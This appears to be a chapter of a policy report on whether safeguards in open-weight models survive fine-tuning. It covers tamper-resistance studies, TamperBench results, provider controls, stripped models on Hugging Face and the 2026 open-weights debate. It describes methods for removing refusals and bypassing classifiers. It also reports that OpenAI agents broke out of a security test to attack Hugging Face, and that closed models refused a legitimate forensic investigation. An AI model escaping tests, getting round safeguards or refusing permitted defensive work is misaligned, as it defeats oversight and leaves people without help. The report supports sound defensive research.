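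It would be even better to vary the values in the pretraining data and see whether models return to good conduct as readily as to bad. Ji and colleagues say they couldn't afford to follow models through all of pretraining and post-training. They could compare different amounts of pretraining only because the makers of TinyLlama, a small open model, had released versions saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

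## Tests of models hardened against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning easily removes ordinary refusal training, so several groups have designed post-training meant to withstand further fine-tuning. If one of these defences worked, it would matter less who trained a model from scratch and how carefully, because any developer could harden a finished model just before releasing it.

### Three ways to harden a model

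Circuit breaking changes how a model processes harmful text. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, and it helps to think of each list as an arrow with a direction. The developer keeps a copy of the original model and trains the new version so that, on harmful text, its arrows point at right angles to the copy's. The cosine of the angle between two arrows *a* and *b* measures how far they agree:

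cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Circuit breaking compares the model's internal activity with the original model's, using cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes it from 1 towards 0 on harmful text. Another part of the training preserves the model's other behaviour, including its refusals. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) compares the method with a monitor that watches the internal activity and stops the answer when it detects something harmful. Unlike a monitor, circuit breaking is part of the weights, so it stays with a downloaded copy.

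In latent adversarial training, a program looks for small changes to the model's internal activity that would make it comply with a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Developers hope that a model trained this way will also resist attacks they didn't think of. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the method helped against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

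Neither method rehearses the attack that worries open-weight developers most, which is fine-tuning. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, does. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mainly used it to suppress knowledge related to weapons. They first trained the model so that its internal activity on such text looked like random noise. Then came 750 rounds of rehearsal. In each round, a program played the attacker, fine-tuning the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back, and measured how much had returned. It then adjusted the weights the model had before the attack, so that the same attack would achieve less. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

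λ₁ × *L*(model after the attack) + λ₂ × *R*(model before the attack)

*L* is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, *R* is low when the unattacked model still performs well on harmless text, and the two λs are their weights. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted *L* four times as heavily as *R*.

The choice of *L* mattered. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to make them rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered and succeeded. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible words. In rehearsal, this eventually thwarted the attacker at every step.

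### TAR's results and the first re-test

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's post-trained model with 8 billion weights, and measured its knowledge with the WMDP benchmark, which O'Brien and colleagues also used. The undefended model answered 70.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly. The TAR model scored 28.1 per cent before any attack, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and averaged 35.2 per cent after 26 fine-tuning attacks, which normally ran for 500 steps. Models with the other defences they tested on biology each averaged at least 61 per cent after the attacks.

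The defence reduced accuracy on general questions outside biology from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. It also worked less well at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 64 per cent of the time against the TAR version, compared with 72.5 per cent for the original model and 85 per cent for one with circuit breaking.

An early version of the paper had claimed more, including resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tests against 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked those claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which they could do because Tamirisa and colleagues had published their code and the defended model.

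Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the original attacks five times each, varying only the random choices in training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the re-test, the best of the five runs exceeded 60 per cent for every attack. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported them, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

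They also worked out why some runs failed. The model's errors rose sharply in the first few steps, and the resulting changes to the weights seem to have damaged the model before it could learn anything. When the researchers adjusted the training schedule to keep the early steps stable, the model reliably regained the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid building a defence that worked only at the start of an attack, but they seem not to have fully succeeded.

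Qi and colleagues recovered most of the TAR model's biology score by fine-tuning it on text that its makers had chosen as safe to keep. That text should not have taught the model anything about weapons, so it had probably never lost the knowledge. A similar defence called RepNoise, which was supposed to remove harmful information from a model, largely stopped working after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning filtered models on unrelated text recovered none of the filtered knowledge.

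TAR had side effects that the original tests missed. The defended model often responded with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score fell from 74 to 5 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 55 to 21 per cent on a programming test. It also became more likely to help with harmful requests unrelated to biology, giving harmful answers to 19 per cent of the requests in one collection, up from 4 per cent.

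### What should count as resistance?

Part of the disagreement is about how to summarise a set of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues reported the average over all of them. Of the 28 attacks in the early version, 20 were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same data, and only two used LoRA, a popular method that needs little compute and trains a small set of added weights. Both LoRA attacks succeeded but hardly affected the average. An average is useful for judging the risk of accidental damage, since ordinary users don't choose their settings to break a safeguard, but the risk from someone who wants to remove it depends on the worst result.

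Qi and colleagues don't think a defence has to stop every attacker. They compare it to safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly promise that a model will resist specified tools for a specified time. The revised TAR paper comes closer to such a promise. It claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, assumes an attacker with limited computing power, and warns that protection varies against LoRA and similar methods. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that they could patch particular weaknesses once they knew about them, though an attacker needs only one unpatched weakness.

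The number of steps is an imperfect measure of an attack's cost, which is roughly that number multiplied by the price of each step, because steps cost more on larger models. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on a forum linked to the effective altruism movement, estimates that the 10,000 steps in the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $200. A defence that holds for ten times as many steps may therefore add very little to an attacker's bill. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes as models grow.

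Che and colleagues tested more defences, but with much shorter attacks. They used eight methods to suppress Llama 3 8B Instruct's knowledge of weapons-related biology, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. No fine-tuning attack ran for more than 16 steps. The table shows the defences described above, along with the unlearning method that Che and colleagues combined with adversarial training.

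| Defence | Biology score before attack (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Unlearning alone | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Unlearning plus adversarial training on internal activity | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

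Circuit breaking kept the biology score near chance under every prompt attack and barely affected conversation, so it is a reasonable choice for a closed model whose customers can only send prompts. But anyone can fine-tune a model they can download, and 16 steps of fine-tuning undid nearly all of the method's effect. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points.

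To compare defences fairly, Che and colleagues used a score that subtracts lost usefulness from lost knowledge:

score = (drop in dangerous knowledge − drop in usefulness) / (original knowledge above chance)

A perfect defence scores 1 and the original model scores 0. Circuit breaking reduced dangerous knowledge by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01, and the original model was 0.45 above chance, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. TAR removed almost as much knowledge but lost 0.38 in usefulness, so it scored only 0.09. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance to fine-tuning unremarkable, since a model that can hardly hold a conversation has little left for an attacker to recover.

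The two re-tests' results for TAR are compatible. TAR mostly withstood the attacks of up to 16 steps, whereas Qi and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000 steps. It does seem to delay an attacker, but not for long, and it makes the model much worse.

Tampering tests can also help a company that never releases its weights. Che and colleagues attacked 65 models to recover biology knowledge, and in 64 of them the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. A closed developer could therefore fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract.

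### TamperBench

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defences, but had tested them in such different ways that they were almost impossible to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for testing every model in the same way. It cites a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other people test them.

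Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from Meta's Llama 3 family, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the French company Mistral. Some were base models, some had been through post-training, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences. The nine kinds of tampering fall into four groups:

- two kinds of benign fine-tuning;
- three kinds of openly harmful fine-tuning, one of them in a language other than English;
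- three kinds that combine harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak, so that the model learns to obey it;
- one that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activity while it answers.

For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. They rejected any combination that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 per cent of its original value. Without this cap, some attacks seem effective but badly damage the model's general abilities. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro when the search optimised only for harmfulness.

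The harmfulness score, called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. Another AI model checks whether the answer to a harmful request is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. StrongREJECT combines these judgments, so a vague or implausible answer scores lower than a detailed one. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the model complied 85 per cent of the time.

Under the most effective attack on each, every model scored above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One version of fine-tuning combined with a jailbreak produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. But its average of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.82 and 0.81 for the two plainest kinds of harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker wouldn't need much ingenuity. Benign fine-tuning also raised the scores, though by much less. These are minimum estimates of the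 danger, because a longer search might have found stronger attacks.

Smaller models looked somewhat safer, but mainly because they were less capable of giving harmful answers. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, and the largest had 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on two larger models. Under one kind of fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

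### How the defended models did

The five defended models included versions hardened with circuit breaking, adversarial training on internal activity and TAR, each released by the method's own developers. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38 per cent of requests on average, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model. The models with circuit breaking and adversarial training refused about as often as the undefended one.

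TAR again made the model much less capable, to a level that few people would accept for ordinary work. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 0.10. Some of the loss came from the model not giving answers in the requested format, but its score rose only to 0.24 when Hossain and colleagues graded more leniently.

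CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, mainly helped against accidental damage. After benign fine-tuning, the defended model had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence, and it kept its general ability. Under malicious attacks, the defended model was no better on average than the undefended one.

A defence may fail a test because the testers applied it badly, so Hossain and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers when they built seven defences and added each to three models. None protected a useful model against all the attacks. The researchers then searched for better settings for two of the defences, TAR and Booster. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves as little as possible.

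The tuned defences helped against a weakened attack, which was limited to 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful examples. After this attack, Qwen3 8B had a harmfulness score of 0.07 with Booster and 0.56 without it, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.22 with a version of TAR and 0.39 without it. Under full-strength fine-tuning, every model with a tuned defence still reached at least 0.82.

This result is more useful to a provider that keeps its weights private than to an open project. Such a provider can limit how long a customer trains and screen out most harmful examples, so the weakened attack is fairly close to one a customer might manage to carry out.

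### Did earlier training make a difference?

Comparing base and post-trained models is a more direct test of whether careful training lasts. In the Qwen3 family, post-training seemed to help. After malicious tampering, the base version of Qwen3 4B averaged 0.84 and the post-trained version 0.76, though their worst cases were only 0.04 apart. The post-trained version refused a little more often, and its harmful answers were slightly less detailed.

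After malicious tampering, the post-trained Llama 3 models usually ended up more harmful than the base versions. The two 8-billion-parameter versions refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers to harmful requests, presumably because it kept its ability to follow instructions after losing its refusals. Post-training can therefore make a model more useful to attackers as well as to other users.

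These results don't show what Alibaba did differently. Hossain and colleagues note that the details of Qwen's safety training are unknown, and the model families also differ in their pretraining. Attacking the published intermediate versions of a fully open model could help, but TamperBench tests Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and doesn't include fully open ones such as OLMo or Apertus. It therefore doesn't show whether a fully open project's choices make refusals harder to remove. The attacks do work on models from three developers with different training, and none of the attacks depends on whether the original data is public.

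*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* comes closer to testing a model made safe from the start. It tests SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained with Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining approach. The other two models are a Qwen model more than five times as large and a small Llama model with a defence meant to make it self-destruct under attack. The three differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of early training. The paper's main argument is that testing only fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

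TamperBench also tests only whether a model will refuse, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover defences that keep knowledge out of a model, such as data filtering. Another toolkit, *TamperTest*, follows a model throughout fine-tuning instead of checking it only before and after. This could distinguish a safeguard that fails immediately from one that holds for most of an attack, even if both end up with the same score.

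Developers could run such tests before deciding whether to release a model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards, and noted that Meta generally didn't publish figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, published a month later, is one exception.

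## What developers can do after release

Safeguards trained into a model rarely survive determined retraining, so a lot depends on what its developer can still do once other people are using it. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers, keeps powers that disappear once people download the weights:

| Power | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Screen fine-tuning data | The provider can read a customer's file and reject it | The person doing the fine-tuning picks the data |
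| Test the altered version | The provider can test it before the customer gets access | The developer can test only the copies that people publish |
| Monitor use | The provider can store and review requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Ban a user | The provider can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Repair a fault | The provider can change the model or its filters for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, which people may ignore |
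| Withdraw the model | The provider can switch it off | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies still work |

A provider has these powers because it runs the model, regardless of who trained it or whether the data is public. A company that offers OLMo 3 through a service can monitor and ban its customers much as OpenAI can, but a banned customer can download OLMo 3 and keep using it.

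### Fine-tuning through a provider

OpenAI's existing customers can still fine-tune some of its older closed models, but not the newer GPT-5 models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, a customer complains that supervised fine-tuning works only with versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only with o4-mini, which OpenAI will switch off later in 2026. Google Cloud and AWS also let customers fine-tune some closed models.

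OpenAI automatically checks a newly fine-tuned model's refusals, and a fine-tuning job can fail at that step. Screening of fine-tuning data can miss harmful examples, as it did when Qi and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider that misses a harmful file can still notice suspicious requests later and shut down the customised model.

OpenAI can shut down every customised version of a base model at once by retiring the base. This is useful if the base turns out to be dangerous, but it is bad for a hospital that has spent months testing its own version. Customers who still want to change a model's weights after January 2027 will have to go elsewhere. Some will probably move to open-weight models, which they can train on data that nobody has to check.

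### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic could offer different safeguards to different people because it kept the weights private.

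Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. People who used Fable 5 through other companies also lost access. Vercel, one of these companies, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when access would resume. General access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

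Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government was worried because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every other model it tested could write the same code. If so, the suspension took very little away from attackers, while ordinary users lost a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so others could check its claims.

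The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but much weaker evidence that providers do so when they should, because Anthropic was obeying an order it thought was mistaken.

To repair the weakness, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every user of Fable 5 got the new classifier without installing anything. They also got more false alarms in routine programming, because the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones.

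Anthropic doesn't claim that this makes misuse impossible. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, and it relies partly on noticing attacks while they are happening. For this reason it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it admits has a real cost for its relations with them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

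- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to use;
- how easily other people can find it.

Anthropic promises to start countermeasures for the worst cases as soon as it confirms their severity. The developer of a downloaded model could use the same scores to decide whether to publish a warning, but it couldn't force anyone to adopt a countermeasure.

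A provider has none of these powers over a stolen copy of its weights. Intruders at Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for its customers, got access to some customers' unfinished weights, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could alter them as freely as anyone can alter Llama.

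### Counting altered models

People share altered open-weight models mostly through Hugging Face, the leading site for such models. One popular method changes a model's weights so that it loses its ability to refuse, and new software lets people with little expertise use it. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered this way in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News).

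A somewhat broader count gives a similar total. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with at least one of three tags that mean the safeguards are gone. The two figures can't show how much the number grew between May and July, because NPR counted only models altered by one method.

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation in The Irish Times, reports a claim by the maker of one guardrail-removal tool that people have used it to create more than 3,500 models and have downloaded those models 13 million times. The download figure is the biggest number, but the toolmaker has a stake in it. It would average about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models may account for most of them.

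The number of models on a model-hosting site is a poor guide to how many altered models exist. One altered model can appear several times, because people upload compressed versions for different computers, while others never appear. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and a count of public models would not include a copy like that unless somebody uploaded it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes how hard it is to pick out these models among the vast number on the site, and identifies them by tracing relationships between models and datasets.

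Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may try twenty models in an afternoon, while a company may download one model once and serve it to thousands of people. Even downloading a malicious model doesn't always lead to harm. Hugging Face removed five models that criminals had rigged to infect computers, but by then they had been downloaded 2,807 times, according to the Hong Kong report *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃). Two of the five worked only if the user copied a command from the model's answer and ran it, so there could be far fewer victims than downloads.

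There is less evidence of actual harm than the counts suggest. The developers of downloaded models can't see what people ask the models, and WXXI News calls the evidence anecdotal. Its examples include people who made pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and advice on a crime forum about getting a model to help with scam calls. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier findings that criminals increasingly ran malicious services on uncensored models. So at least some criminals find these models useful, but nobody can tell from this evidence how many crimes the models made possible.

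The harm that altered models add is even harder to measure. Somebody who gets dangerous instructions from one might have found them in a library or talked a closed model into giving them. NPR points out that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence and to make sexual images of children. Researchers would have to compare what similar people can do with an altered model, with an ordinary one and with no model at all, because the number of uploads doesn't measure the added harm.

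The risk may still be large. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, a version with its restrictions removed complied with every harmful request. An altered version of a weak model may do little more than a search engine, but the same alteration matters more as models improve.

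### What the hosting site can do

Once a developer has released a model's weights, the site that distributes altered copies has more power over those copies than the developer does. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. It prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. People can disagree about whether a model that never refuses requests is "designed" for any of this, since such models are also used for legitimate security research.

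Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face enforces its rules unevenly. In early October 2026, it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up another altered version from the same uploader, which users can download only after accepting conditions, and models that other people openly advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't respond when he asked why it had removed one and not the others.

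I think stricter enforcement could help. Taking down altered models won't stop a skilled attacker, but it could put off people who would otherwise just download one. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from handing the results to everyone. Takedowns do nothing about copies people have already downloaded, and the maker of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he is preparing to keep the tool available if sites start removing altered models.

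Stricter control also has drawbacks. Irene Solaiman, who runs public policy at Hugging Face, said on a podcast that the site is "necessarily permissive" towards its contributors. According to Clubic, she fears that repeated attacks on open platforms will push them to restrict access, for instance by letting only verified members publish models, which would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundations for the popular removal method, would like something between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. He suggests research into ways of customising a model without removing all its safeguards. Such a method would suit people with legitimate reasons to alter a model, but others could still choose to remove all the safeguards.

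Hugging Face has more control when it runs a model on its own computers, as it does with many small public applications. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined popular image tools of this kind and set up some of its own to see what people asked for. It found that 73 per cent of the requests were sexual, and 83 per cent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3 per cent of the tools it audited showed any evidence of safeguards. The percentages don't carry over to language models, because these tools generate images and the popular ones may attract unusual users. But records of real requests are much better evidence of misuse than download counts. The audit also shows that a company can host a model without using the control that hosting gives it.

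### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, set off a public argument about such models in July 2026 by nearly matching the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open-source models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying US research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

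US technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories when Anthropic answered the letter three days later, and there were more than 270 by 3 August. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend even though both offer mostly closed models.

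The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still argue against prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. They also expect many independent teams to find and fix more faults than one company can, and warn that closed models create "single points of failure". The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates this last danger, since one government order cut off every user at once, which couldn't have happened to people running a downloaded model on their own machines. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the suspension made it reasonable to worry about restrictions on open models too.

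Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, provides the best evidence for the signatories' point about defenders. It describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from beginning to end. To reconstruct the attack, the company wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading closed models, but the work meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

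Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, later added that an open model can quickly be trained further for such work, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

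The attackers turned out to be OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security test. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, argues that the incident counts against a "walled garden" approach to AI, since the damage didn't involve open weights. That is a fair argument against relying on closed weights alone to keep people safe, but it doesn't show that releasing weights is safe. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and Wolf accepts that features that help defenders can also help attackers.

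A closed provider could instead give vetted defenders a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a company under attack would need to have that access already, and it would still have to send sensitive data to someone else. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own systems before an attack, which most of them can do only with open weights.

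### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a response on 27 July denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning US businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

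He does think open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he rejects their assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

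Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, and Anthropic competes with those models. The Next Web notes that the White House has accused the maker of Kimi K3 of training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable, which gives Anthropic a more direct commercial grievance than any other company in the dispute. It adds that Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its safety case wrong.

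The two sides disagree less than their argument suggested, and their remaining disagreement may have different answers in different fields. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find and repair faults straight away, and the Hugging Face investigation is one case where open weights helped. In biology, defenders can't patch the human body as they would software, so wide access to a dangerous model looks much worse. A developer could reasonably release the weights of a model that is good at programming but withhold those of a model that is good at designing pathogens.

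Amodei proposes requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempting weaker models built by start-ups and universities. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. Testers would need to fine-tune an open-weight model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

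## Maintaining and inspecting open projects

A developer can test a model carefully before release and still miss faults. Supporters of fully open projects expect outsiders to find some of these faults in what the project publishes, and the project to fix them. OLMo 3 and Apertus are good cases for checking this because both projects publish far more than most and have since released new versions.

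### What the two projects publish

Ai2 publishes the mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens it made for pretraining OLMo 3, and the pool of 9 trillion it drew them from. Ettinger and colleagues also link to the data for each step of post-training, the code for data preparation, training and testing, the training logs, and weights saved during training. A researcher who can't work with trillions of tokens can use a sample of 150 billion.

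The Apertus project releases scripts that rebuild its pretraining data, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain what they left out. They removed toxic text, personal information, and web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 even to pages collected in earlier years.

A published record can be better for one version than for another. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) grades the summaries of training data that EU law requires from developers. It gave the first Apertus summary 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness, the highest marks it had given at the time. For the next version, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary's section on general information only 47.6 per cent for clarity.

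### Safety training and test results

Some of the safety work on Apertus took place during pretraining. The researchers used the Goldfish objective to keep the models from reciting their training text. It leaves out some tokens from the prediction task, so a model is never trained to predict a whole passage. They report that this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages that were repeated 128 times in training.

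In preference training, Apertus's developers handled controversial topics separately from ordinary ones. They also published the Swiss AI Charter, which sets out the principles they wanted the model to follow. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* claims that Apertus 1.5 follows these principles more closely than the first version did. Because the charter is public, outsiders can measure the model against it.

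Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran standard safety tests and wrote their own, which covers nine kinds of harm, such as discrimination, dangerous misinformation and poor responses to people at risk of self-harm. They also tried prompts that a malicious or misguided user might write. They found faults in existing safety tests, including one that wrongly marked an answer as toxic, so some of the errors in a model's safety score may come from the test.

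The newer version came out before its detailed test results. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, lists tests of bias, toxic language, jailbreaks in several languages and dangerous knowledge, including WMDP. The scores were due some weeks later in a technical report. Someone who downloaded the model on the first day had to rely on the results for its predecessor or run the tests themselves.

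OLMo 3's safety training used example dialogues that, as Tice and colleagues noted, mostly concern misuse. The table in which Ettinger and colleagues summarise the results for their best model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, covers mathematics, reasoning, programming, instructions, knowledge and chat, with no line for safety. The same table shows how far apart the two projects are in ability:

| Test | OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
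|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 96.2 | 36.2 | 95.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 93.8 | 70.4 | 86.5 |

The comparison puts Apertus at a disadvantage because its first version, unlike the other two models, couldn't reason step by step before answering. But ability affects how much good a careful project can do. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some users were calling Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its launch, and people who give up on a safe model may turn to one whose makers took less care. Swissinfo also reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, so many people did try it.

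### New versions and who pays for them

Ai2 released OLMo 3.1 less than a month after OLMo 3. Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1* reports that Ai2 trained the Think version with reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which raised its score on one instruction-following test by more than 20 points. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use, the extra training would cost about $226,000, or 8 per cent of their estimate for the original. Updating a model can therefore be much cheaper than building one. But these gains in ability don't show how quickly Ai2 would repair a safety fault.

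In October 2026, Ai2 also published Olmo-core 3, redesigned training code for models that use only some of their weights for each token.

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, about ten months after the first version. The researchers trained the old weights further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS (2026), quotes Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, saying that the update takes account of feedback on the first release. The centre adds that the team plans regular updates over the coming years.

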